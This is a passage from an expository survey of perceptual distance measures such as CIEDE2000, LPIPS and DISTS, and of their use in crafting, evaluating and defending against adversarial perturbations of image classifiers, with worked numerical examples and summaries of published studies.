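PerC-AL's perturbations are 38% longer than DDN's, and their largest change is more than twice as big, but their colour distance is half as large. The pixel changes grow because, as in the two-pixel example of the previous section, fooling the classifier takes a longer perturbation when the change goes where the formula counts it least, such as the blue channel of a bright green leaf.

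The benefit to viewers is less certain. Four of the five attacks already averaged well below the just noticeable value of about 1 per pixel, so halving the distance may make no visible difference to most pictures. Zhao, Liu and Larson acknowledge that the advantage may be slight for small perturbations. It should be more visible when the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, which takes larger changes. In a test where the wrong class led by a wide margin, the average distance per pixel was 0.80 for DDN and 0.39 for PerC-AL. Zhao, Liu and Larson find their own images more acceptable to look at, but did not test this on other people. Rony and colleagues also later found errors in PerC-AL's code, which make the exact distances doubtful.

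Zhao, Liu and Larson report that neither their attacks nor conventional ones hide changes well in smooth areas of low saturation, such as an overcast sky or a concrete wall. For pictures with some texture, they multiply each pixel's colour difference by one minus a measure of local variation, which moves the perturbation from smooth areas to detailed ones.

CIEDE2000 also compares one pair of colours at a time, so making every pixel of a grey wall slightly lighter gives about the same distance as making alternate pixels lighter and darker by the same amount. From across a room, the alternating pixels blend into the original grey, but the uniformly lightened wall still looks lighter.

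## Distances computed from neural network features

A network trained to recognise objects responds to small patterns such as edges in its early layers, and to larger and more complex patterns in its later ones. A distance between these responses therefore depends on how the changed pixels are arranged, which a formula that compares one pixel at a time ignores. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested such distances against human judgements and called their own version Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS).

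### Computing LPIPS

Each layer of such a network outputs a grid of positions. At each position it gives a list of numbers called activations, with one number for each pattern, or channel, that the layer detects. Computing LPIPS takes four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers. With AlexNet, a recognition network from 2012, there are five.
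2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, so that the new list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula,

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{ij}) \big\|_2^2 .$$

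Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the normalised list at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid, and $w_l$ holds the channel weights. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes this distance as a weighted mean squared error computed on normalised activations.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and the activations at one position are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the changed image. Dividing each by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, the squared differences add up to 0.08. If the changed image gave (6, 8) instead, dividing by 10 would give (0.6, 0.8) again, and the difference would be zero. LPIPS therefore compares the mix of patterns at each position and ignores the overall strength of the response.

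To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which was closer to the original. A measure's score is the share of people who agree with its choice, averaged over patches. Guessing scores 50%, and one person's answers agree with other people's 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel difference scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Three recognition networks with all weights equal scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, so the best of them closed about four-fifths of the gap between guessing and human agreement.

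Most of the benefit comes from the network, and the learned weights add little. VGG, a larger network than AlexNet, has 1,472 of these weights, one per channel. On pictures produced by real image-processing software, learned weights raised the three networks' scores by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole network on the human answers improved its score on distortions like those in the training data, but lowered it on pictures from real software. The network doesn't need to learn object names either. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well, while untrained networks with random weights were not much better than the simple formulas.

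### Noise combined with small movements

In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) believed they were the first to apply measures like LPIPS to adversarial images. A slight bend in a picture is hard to see but changes many pixel values, so they combined ordinary noise with a "flow" that moves each pixel a small distance.

They attacked a network that they had trained to classify small photographs and resist both kinds of change. Noise of up to 8 levels per value lowered its accuracy to 36.1%, with an average LPIPS of 0.0028. Also allowing movements of up to 0.4 pixels made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 22.8%, and slightly less noticeable by this measure, with an average LPIPS of 0.0026.

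In another experiment, Jordan and colleagues minimised LPIPS directly, with no limit on either kind of change. The combined search ended at a distance about a third lower than the search that used only noise. But unlimited noise can turn any image into any other, so the noise-only search could have reached the same images but did not find them. The smallest distance an attack finds therefore depends on how it represents changes. Jordan and colleagues judged similarity by LPIPS and SSIM, without human viewers.

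### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues put LPIPS in the place of the true perceptual distance $d^*$. They join the normalised activations of all layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$, scaled for the size of each layer. Their neural perceptual threat model for an image $x$ then contains every misclassified image $x'$ with

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

They leave out the learned weights and, unlike Zhang and colleagues, take the square root of the total. A distance of 0.5 here would be 0.25 without the square root, so LPIPS values from different papers are often not comparable. With AlexNet, a distance of 0.5 allows the two images' activation vectors at a typical position to differ by an angle of about 13 degrees, if the change is spread evenly over the five layers.

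The distance can come from the network under attack, which makes the attack self-bounded, or from a separate network, which makes it externally bounded. Against one defended network, the strongest self-bounded attack reduced accuracy to 39.6%, while the strongest attack bounded by AlexNet reduced it to 2.4%. (The distance limits were 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, because AlexNet gives distances about twice as large.) A self-bounded attack is probably harder because it must change the network's answer while barely changing the activations that produce it. Self-bounding also gives each classifier its own definition of a small perturbation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use AlexNet for all their main evaluations.

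### The best step under a learned distance

Their first attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), adapts the projection method. When the limit is on the perturbation's length, the best small step follows the gradient of the loss, but this isn't true when the limit is on LPIPS, because equal changes to two pixels can affect the activations by very different amounts.

For a small change $\delta$, the activations move by approximately $J\delta$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. The squared distance is then about $\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$, which is the quadratic distance from the section on minimisation, with $M = J^\top J$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the best step of size $\eta$ solves

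$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} g\|_2} .$$

This step favours pixel changes that affect the classifier's loss a lot and the activations only a little.

The formula is impractical to compute directly. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ has about 22.7 billion entries. Storing it would take about 90 gigabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. The conjugate gradient method avoids both by solving $M\delta = g$ using only products of $M$ with vectors. To compute such a product, Laidlaw and colleagues move the image slightly in the direction $v$ and measure how the activations change, which gives $Jv$. Backpropagation then multiplies the result by $J^\top$.

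In the two-pixel example with weights 1 and 9 and $g = (1, 1)$, the exact answer is (1, 1/9). The first pass follows the gradient and stops at (0.2, 0.2). There $M\delta$ is (0.2, 1.8), so the equation is still off by (0.8, −0.8). The second pass uses this error to choose a new direction and adds (0.8, −0.089), which gives the exact answer. In general, the method needs one pass for each distinct weight $M$ has when rewritten in the directions that make it diagonal, and an image can have many thousands of these weights. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five passes, so their step is a compromise between the plain gradient and the ideal step.

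### Staying inside the limit

When a step goes outside the limit, PPGD can project it back by bisection or by Newton's method. Bisection shrinks the whole perturbation. Newton's method calculates how fast the distance falls in its steepest direction and moves just far enough in that direction to remove the excess, and two or three repetitions are usually enough. Newton's method therefore removes the parts of the perturbation that add most to the distance and largely keeps the rest.

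Under the AlexNet limit, a defended network's accuracy against PPGD was 45.2% when the attack used bisection for its projection and 28.7% when it used Newton's method. The choice of projection method can therefore change the measured accuracy by more than 16 percentage points. In self-bounded attacks, however, bisection was the more effective method.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), postpones projection to the end. It maximises

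$$\mathcal{L}(x') - \lambda \max\!\big(0,\; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the amount by which the best wrong class leads the right one. The search starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten, up to 100, whenever a run ends outside the limit. It also controls the size of each step in LPIPS rather than in pixel values. A small trial move shows how fast the distance grows in the chosen direction, and the attack scales the real move to match. Steps shrink from $\epsilon$ to a tenth of $\epsilon$ during the run.

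LPA reduced the defended network's accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 28.7% for PPGD. But LPA's penalty is zero anywhere inside the limit, so nothing pushes the search towards a smaller change once it has fooled the model. LPA's images can therefore be more noticeable than necessary, unlike those from a search that minimises the distance.

### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven attacks at three limits each. Participants recruited online saw one image of a pair for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. They then said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People wrongly called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

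The table gives the share of altered pairs that people called different. The last column gives each attack's success at its medium limit against a network trained to resist that attack.

| Attack | What it limits | Small | Medium | Large | Success at medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change (2, 4 or 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% | 44.3% |
| L2 | length of the change | 8% | 12% | 51% | 59.0% |
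| JPEG | changes to the values stored by JPEG compression | 6% | 16% | 51% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | movement of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | shifts of colour | 14% | 42% | 75% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | LPIPS (0.25, 0.5 or 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS (0.25, 0.5 or 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% | 98.4% |

PPGD is the most impressive attack because, at its medium limit, it succeeded more often than any of the five older attacks and people called its images different less often. LPA was stronger still, but the claim that its images remain imperceptible is doubtful. People called 27% of its altered pairs and 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a d-prime of about 1.1, above the 0.95 that corresponds to the usual threshold in a two-item forced choice. (A model designed for same-or-different tests would give a higher value.) The two attacks also show that the same LPIPS limit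 can permit different degrees of visibility, although PPGD may have stayed further below the limit.

These conditions made the perturbations somewhat harder to notice, because a blank screen between two brief views hides the flicker that would reveal a small change, and participants could not study the pictures side by side. They called 39% of pairs different at an L∞ limit of 8/255, while participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study flagged over 80% of altered pictures at the same limit.

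To test LPIPS, the researchers calculated the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each limit and compared it with the share of image pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 for the AlexNet version of LPIPS and lower for the plain length of the perturbation. Even distances computed from an untrained network's activations did better than plain length.

The 0.94 correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it is little evidence of how well LPIPS works on individual images. Suppose one attack has LPIPS distances around 0.2 and people notice 10% of its images, while another has distances around 0.8 and people notice 50%. The averages are perfectly correlated, but LPIPS might still be useless for predicting which of the second attack's images people notice. Some correlation was also inevitable, because raising an attack's limit normally raises both the distance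 and the detection rate.

An attacker hiding one perturbation and anyone setting a single limit for a whole collection both need the measure to work for individual images. With only about five answers per pair, the detection rate for a single image has a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points, so these data could support only a weak test of individual images. *SCOOTER* reports correlations for individual images, which are at most 0.3 for most attacks, but its raters did not see the originals.

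### Training against the perceptual attack

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by attacking it throughout training and training it to give the correct outputs for the altered images. The network usually resists only the kind of change it was trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that training against LPIPS-limited changes would protect against many kinds at once. They used a faster version of LPA that increases $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 in a single run and skips the final projection.

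The tests used 100 of ImageNet's classes. The "union" column gives the share of images on which a network withstood all five of the older attacks at their medium limits.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Union of five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| One of the five attacks at random each time | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
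| LPIPS from the network itself | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The network trained with LPIPS had not been trained on any of the five attacks, but its union accuracy was more than twice that of the network trained with L2. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with measurements of the adversarial images from all five attacks. The images' pixel norms varied so much that an L2 limit covering all of them would be too wide for training, while their LPIPS distances were similar enough for one moderate limit to cover them.

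The result is sensitive to that limit. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cut the union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%. Adding the missing projection had almost the same effect, apparently because the unprojected images had been exceeding the limit. The advantage over training on several attacks is also smaller on CIFAR-10. Always training on whichever attack did the most damage gave 21.4% and slightly better accuracy on clean images, but took about four times as long.

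The least encouraging results are in the last column of the table, where the defended networks failed on nearly every image even though the attacks stayed within the threat model they were trained for.

### Guarantees under LPIPS

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, dealt with this weakness by building the distance into the classifier. The classifier stores a set of learned example images, called prototypes, and gives each new image the label of the nearest prototype in LPIPS. If the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance 0.6 and the nearest of any other class is at 1.4, changing the image by 0.4 in LPIPS can at most bring both distances to 1.0, so no smaller perturbation can change the label. In general, the guaranteed distance is half the gap between the distances to those two prototypes.

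The proof requires only the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. LPIPS satisfies it in its square-root form but not in its squared form. For example, for points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on clean images and a guaranteed 40.5% under attack. The network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained reached 71.6% and 9.8%. The true gap under attack is at least this large, because 40.5% is a lower bound on the prototype classifier's accuracy, while 9.8% is an upper bound that a better attack could reduce.

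However, the same proof would work for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, even one unrelated to vision. As with proofs for pixel norms, the guarantee covers unnoticed changes only to the extent that the distance measures how noticeable a change is.

Learned distances also did not quickly replace pixel norms in standard tests. In 2023, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* noted that RobustBench, a popular public ranking of defended networks, had leaderboards only for L2 and L∞. The paper also warned that training with one distance and one search method may protect a network only against the patterns of change that this combination produces. The same could apply to training with LPIPS.

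### Similar content and invisible changes

Zhang and colleagues also ran a same-or-different test, because judging which of two distorted patches is closer to an original does not show whether people would notice either distortion. Laidlaw and colleagues later adopted the same procedure. Measures that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93 across networks.

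This is reassuring about the choice of network, but less so about small changes. In the same-or-different test, people judged 72% of the distorted pairs to be different, so most of the distortions were well above threshold. A measure can rank blur, noise and warping correctly at such strengths and still be wrong about which faint change people will detect first. The patches were also only 64 pixels wide, partly to keep people's attention on low-level detail instead of what the picture showed.

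Several newer distances give more weight to content. DISTS, which also uses a recognition network, is designed to tolerate the replacement of one patch of texture with another of the same kind, because two samples of the same lawn look alike even if no blade of grass is in the same place. Someone comparing them side by side could still find differences everywhere. DreamSim was trained on human choices about whole pictures, which depend on layout and subject as well as colour and texture. Distances based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, can be small for two separate photographs of the same scene.

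These distances suit tasks such as finding similar pictures, but a low value is weak evidence that nobody would notice a change. A network that measures similarity well can also still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that small perturbations can fool both LPIPS and DreamSim, and builds distances from versions of CLIP trained to resist them. An earlier alternative, *LipSim* (2023), has a proven limit on how much a small pixel change can alter the distance.

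LPIPS has a milder form of the same problem. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used it in place of length in the penalty method. The perturbations became much larger in pixel terms and often resembled changes in lighting or contrast. The normalisation step may contribute, since strengthening all the activations at a position by the same factor adds nothing to the distance.

Wang and colleagues also had the classifiers label the perturbations alone. The classifiers assigned 73% to 87% of the LPIPS perturbations the label of either the original or the adversarial image, compared with 36% to 48% of perturbations that minimised length. The LPIPS perturbations evidently contain recognisable parts of the picture, whereas those that minimised length look more like noise. Wang and colleagues call the LPIPS perturbations invisible and support this with example images, but the altered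 images, like the relit portraits discussed earlier, may look different beside the original.

Averaging over positions can also give a conspicuous local change a small distance. Suppose a perturbation affects only a square of 22 × 22 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, about 1% of its area, and rotates the activation vectors there by 60 degrees in all five AlexNet layers. The squared difference is 1 per affected position in each layer, so the total is about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and the distance is 0.22. (This ignores the way deeper layers spread a local change over a wider area.) That distance is within even the smallest limit in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, although such a change would probably be a visible blotch. The same rotation across the whole picture would give a distance of 2.2.

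## How measures fail when they are optimised

LPIPS can assign a small distance to a visible blotch. This error does little harm when LPIPS only scores existing pictures, because few of them contain such a blotch. A search for an adversarial perturbation is far more likely to run into the error, because it looks for low distances, including incorrect ones.

Suppose a measure equals true noticeability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and true noticeability has a standard deviation of 3 across a database of rated pictures. The measure's correlation with the truth is then 0.95, which would count as excellent. But if we choose the lowest-scoring of 1,000 altered images that are all equally noticeable, its score will on average be about 3.2 too low, an error larger than the standard deviation of true noticeability across the database. A gradient search effectively chooses among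 far more than 1,000 images, so the error can be even larger.

Rated databases are also poor at revealing these errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, badly underweighting 100 of them hardly affected how the measure ranked ordinary noise, but the perturbation that minimised the measure was then far from the least noticeable one.

A measure can also overrate a change, giving a high distance to something nobody notices. This is a less serious fault in an objective than underrating. A search that minimises the distance avoids overrated changes, so it may miss some well-hidden perturbations, but overrating won't cause a visible perturbation to be scored as hidden.

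### Making two measures compete

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, used this weakness to compare two measures. One search holds the first measure fixed and finds the pictures that score highest and lowest on the second. Another search swaps the two measures. People then look at both pairs, and the better measure is the one whose highest- and lowest-scoring pictures are easier to tell apart.

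The two-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose measure A adds the squared changes to the two pixels, and measure B multiplies the second squared change by 9 before adding. With A fixed at 1, B ranges from 1, when only the first pixel changes, to 9, when only the second does. With B fixed at 1, A ranges from 0.11, when only the second pixel changes, by a third, to 1, when only the first changes, by 1. If B matches human vision, people will see a large difference in visibility between the two extreme pictures with equal A and hardly any between the two with equal B, so B is the better measure.

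Wang and Simoncelli demonstrated the method on SSIM and mean squared error (the average squared pixel change) by finding the pictures with the best and worst SSIM at the same mean squared error. The first human evidence came from a pilot with five observers, which they presented in 2005. They left a full experiment with more pictures for future work.

The test needs only a few human comparisons, but it shows only which of the two measures is better, and the better one may still be poor. It also can't reveal a fault that both measures share. If A and B both gave the second pixel zero weight, changing that pixel wouldn't help either search.

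Ding and colleagues object that the synthesised pictures may be highly unnatural and so of limited practical importance. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) avoids this by selecting pairs from 94,880 distorted versions of 4,744 photographs, and uses them to compare 16 measures. This is a suitable test for a measure meant to score ordinary distortions, but a weaker one for a measure used as an objective, because a search for a perturbation is not confined to a database and can also produce unnatural pictures.

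### A measure's own extremes

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) tests each measure on its own. For a small change $\delta$, a squared distance between network activations is approximately $\delta^\top M\delta$, with $M = J^\top J$ as in the previous section. An eigenvector of $M$ is a direction that $M$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Among all changes of the same length, the distance is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and smallest along the one with the smallest. With two pixels weighted 1 and 9, each eigenvector changes one pixel alone, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 9.

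If the measure is right, the sizes at which people just notice these two changes should satisfy

$$\frac{T_{\text{least}}}{T_{\text{most}}} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

which is 3 in the example. A measure that has little to do with human vision would pick two directions that people find about equally visible, and the measured ratio would be close to 1. Berardino and colleagues therefore score each measure by the average logarithm of the human ratio.

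The matrix is too large to store, but multiplying it by a picture takes little compute. The method starts from random noise, then repeatedly multiplies by $M$ and rescales. In the example, (1, 1) becomes (1, 9) and then (1, 81), so the vector soon points almost entirely along the second pixel. Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of $M$ and repeating the process gives the least noticeable direction.

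The experiment used six photographs. Observers saw the original and a distorted copy for a second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. Each distortion took 120 trials, and the threshold was the distortion size at which an observer chose correctly 75% of the time.

Three models that Berardino and colleagues fitted to a database of human ratings predicted ratings of new pictures about equally well. The correlations were 0.86 for a general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a weighted sum of squared differences in the layers of VGG16, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of the first relay between eye and cortex. But when nineteen people judged the models' own extreme distortions, the 12-parameter model did much better than the other two, which did slightly worse than the early layers of VGG16 did without any fitting to ratings.

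One simplified version of the relay model had a correlation of only 0.74, but it also beat the network, whose correlation was 0.86. This version kept gain control, which divides each response by the local brightness, much as Weber's law would suggest. Berardino and colleagues conclude that building in known features of the visual system restricts a model in a way that helps it generalise. The large network could fit the ratings in ways that had little to do with vision.

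A test on VGG16 alone, with ten observers, is more directly relevant to distances like LPIPS. In deeper layers, the distortions predicted to be most visible were easier for people to see, but the ones predicted to be least visible generally were too. A search that minimised a distance based only on deep layers would therefore tend to find changes that people notice fairly easily. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the picture has pixels, so some changes to the picture must have no effect on the distance to first order, like changes to the zero-weight pixel in the two-pixel example.

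The score is a ratio, so a measure can do well because its most noticeable distortion is glaring, even if its least noticeable one is only moderately hard to see. For hiding a perturbation, the least noticeable distortion is the one that mainly matters. An adversarial search also doesn't go exactly to the least noticeable direction, because that direction may not affect the classifier. It follows $M^{-1}g$, which divides the classifier's gradient along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue and so favours directions with low eigenvalues.

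*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several models at once by looking for the two distortions whose relative visibility varies most from model to model. On the relay model and its three simplified versions, random distortions produced nearly the same visibility ratio for every model, while the optimised pair separated the models clearly.

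They compared the models with human vision only by looking at the pictures themselves. When they scaled the two distortions to be equally detectable according to one of the simplified models, one distortion was obvious and the other invisible. The simplest model, which has no gain control, looked about as good as the full model on this pair, although it did worst of the four in Berardino and colleagues' experiment. A single pair of distortions can reveal a fault in a model, but it is weak evidence for ranking models.

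### Eleven measures as training objectives

Ding and colleagues found that training with LPIPS could produce better image-restoration networks than training with VSI, even though LPIPS correlated much less with human ratings. They trained 44 networks, one for each combination of eleven measures and four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small pictures fourfold, and compressing pictures to about a quarter of a bit per pixel. Each network was first trained to minimise the average absolute pixel difference and then switched to its assigned measure. At least five people judged each of 4,400 pairs of results from 20 photographs, with the original shown between the two versions and no time limit.

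MS-SSIM and the average absolute difference were best for removing noise, while LPIPS and DISTS were best for the other three tasks. Many of the measures did worse than the average absolute difference, the simplest in the set.

Poor training does not explain why people disliked these pictures. A network that has properly minimised its own measure should score better on it than networks trained on any of the other measures. This was true of 43 of the 44 networks, and the exception came second.

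The faults in the pictures often match what the measure leaves out:

| Measure | What it compares | Fault in the resulting pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | mainly the strength of local edges | ringing (false lines beside edges) |
| Most Apparent Distortion | simple statistics of filter responses | white dots |
| VIF | information preserved from the original | exaggerated contrast |
| Average absolute difference, MS-SSIM, NLPD | closeness of pixels or simple local structure | blur |
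| LPIPS, DISTS | network features, including texture | leftover noise in smooth areas |

The last row matters most for adversarial perturbations, which often look like faint noise. Ding and colleagues suggest that LPIPS and DISTS do not distinguish the leftover noise from plausible texture. If so, a search that minimises either distance could add visible noise to a smooth wall while barely increasing that distance.

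Most of the measures were also poor at ranking pictures made by optimisation. For each task, Ding and colleagues compared every measure's ranking of the eleven networks with people's ranking. LPIPS and DISTS had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 in the three tasks other than noise removal, while most of the other measures' rankings agreed little with people's.

They recommend four properties for future measures. The measure should map pictures into a space where a simple distance matches human judgement. Only pictures that look like the original should be at or near distance zero from it. The measure should also have well-behaved gradients and be fast to compute. They know of no measure that has all four properties.

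As the 10,000-pixel example showed, a measure with a unique minimum can still underrate visible changes close to the original. Tests of extreme distortions check for such changes, so they complement Ding and colleagues' test of whether a search recovers the original.

### Unnoticed changes that reverse a comparison

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, looked for cases where a measure overrates the difference between two images. They used the patches that Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS, each with two distorted versions, and kept the 12,227 sets in which all five human judges agreed on which version was closer to the original. They then perturbed the closer version until the measure ranked it as the more distant one.

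The measures were tested against three attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by up to 6.4 levels out of 255 in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes up to 30 small steps, with the total change to each pixel limited to about 3.8 levels. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel by any amount and needs only the measure's output, not its gradient. The table covers only the sets that each measure ranked correctly before the attack.

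| Measure | Correct before attack | Reversed by one step | Reversed by 30 steps | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM (learned) | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

DISTS agreed with people almost as often as the better version of LPIPS did, and its judgements were much harder to reverse by changing many pixels slightly. A measure can therefore resist those attacks and still agree with people. Resisting one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resisting another, though, since changing a single pixel reversed DISTS's judgement in two-thirds of cases.

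Ghildyal and Liu call the perturbations imperceptible based on pixel error and their own inspection. This is plausible for the 30-step attack, because people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study seldom noticed changes of up to 4 levels, though the pictures in that study were larger. It is less convincing for the one-pixel attack. In Ghildyal and Liu's example, the root-mean-square error is 1.38 levels over a 64 × 64 patch, so the altered pixel must have changed by about 88 levels in each colour if all three colours changed equally. They describe this change as hardly visible but did not test it with other viewers.

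The effect on a search for hidden perturbations is milder than these percentages suggest. An attack that raises the LPIPS distance of an unnoticed change shows that a search could wrongly exclude some hidden perturbations, but not that perturbations with a low distance are visible. Ghildyal and Liu also ran the attack in reverse, lowering the distance of the worse picture. This is closer to what a minimising search does, but reversing the ranking of two distorted pictures is a different task from hiding a change to a clean one.

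### Averaging and adversarial training

E-LPIPS applies random transformations to the images and averages the resulting LPIPS distances. A transformation such as a small shift would weaken a perturbation that fools LPIPS only when every pixel is exactly in place, so the perturbation would affect the average less than a single LPIPS distance. An attacker may still succeed by averaging gradients over the same transformations, although Ghildyal and Liu describe E-LPIPS as robust to attacks of that kind. Averaging over many versions also multiplies the computation at every step of a search.

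Their own test of E-LPIPS used perturbations designed for LPIPS with AlexNet. They kept 2,726 sets of pictures in which slight warping had reversed that measure's ranking without, in their view, becoming visible, and then computed other measures on the same pictures. Warping alone reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings but only 6% of those of LPIPS with VGG. After 20 further steps of pixel changes, the figures were 33% and 43%. Before the attack, E-LPIPS had ranked 90% of the sets correctly, compared with 85% for LPIPS with VGG, so averaging didn't obviously reduce agreement with people. LPIPS with AlexNet had ranked all of these sets correctly, however, which may favour measures that resemble it. The test used E-LPIPS only to score pictures, so it doesn't show what would happen if a search minimised E-LPIPS.

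Borrowed perturbations can also make a measure seem much more robust than it is. The warped pictures reversed only 3% of WaDIQaM's correct rankings, although direct attacks had reversed almost all of them. ST-LPIPS, an earlier measure by Ghildyal and Liu, changes the network's design to tolerate small shifts. With AlexNet, only 4% of its correct rankings were reversed by the warped pictures. On a different collection of 64 × 64 pictures, a direct attack reversed 82% of its correct rankings, compared with 85% for ordinary LPIPS. At 256 × 256 the gap was wider, at 48% compared with 73%.

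*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the measure itself. As with classifiers, this gives evidence only about attacks that someone has tried. Adversarial training may also make the measure agree less with people on ordinary pictures, just as it made Laidlaw and colleagues' classifiers less accurate on clean ones. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* claims the opposite in its title, that measures built from adversarially trained networks can be better as well as more robust.

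Besides scoring perturbations, *R-LPIPS* replaced LPIPS in the attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues. A hardened measure works well as an objective, though, only if it gives visible changes high distances. Training it to ignore small, unnoticed perturbations corrects distances that are too high. Correcting distances that are too low would require training on visible changes that the measure rates as small, and people would have to identify those changes.

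### What a proven bound rules out

*LipSim* replaces evidence from particular attacks with a proven limit on how fast the distance can change. Such a limit has the general form

$$\big|D(x'+\delta,\, x) - D(x',\, x)\big| \le K\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Suppose $K$ is 0.1 and two distorted pictures are at distances 0.30 and 0.50 from the original. Then no attack can reverse their order by adding a perturbation of length less than 2 to the closer picture. For a 64 × 64 colour patch with values between 0 and 1, a length of 2 is a root-mean-square change of about 4.6 levels on the 0–255 scale.

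This bound rules out severe overrating of small changes, but it doesn't rule out underrating, because it limits only how large the distance can be. A formula that returned zero for every pair of pictures would satisfy it. The bound limits the largest eigenvalue of $M$, while a minimising search exploits the smallest ones.

Plain length has the same kind of bound, with $K = 1$, by the triangle inequality. In Ghildyal and Liu's test, it was among the measures hardest to reverse with small changes to many pixels, but it agreed with people least often. A measure can therefore have such a bound and still agree poorly with people, so agreement has to be measured separately. A small $K$ may also be a drawback, because the measure then cannot change much in response to a short perturbation, even a conspicuous one such as a faint regular pattern in a clear sky.

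To support a claim that low values are invisible, a measure would need a bound in the other direction,

$$D(x',\, x) \ge c\, d^*(x',\, x),$$

where $d^*$ is the true perceptual distance and $c$ is a positive constant. Any picture with $D$ at or below $c\,\epsilon^*$ would then be within the perceptibility threshold $\epsilon^*$. Nobody can prove this from the network alone, because nobody has a formula for $d^*$. Experiments with people can only look for violations, which is in effect what tests of extreme distortions do.

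### Reporting nine measures

Researchers can report several measures instead of repairing one. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nine in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, because they argue that single measures can give conflicting results on adversarial images and that optimisation can exploit them. Six compare the altered picture with the original: PSNR (a rescaled mean squared error), MS-SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ and the average change in coarse detail. NIQE and CLIP-IQA score the altered picture alone, and the Fréchet distance compares whole collections of images.

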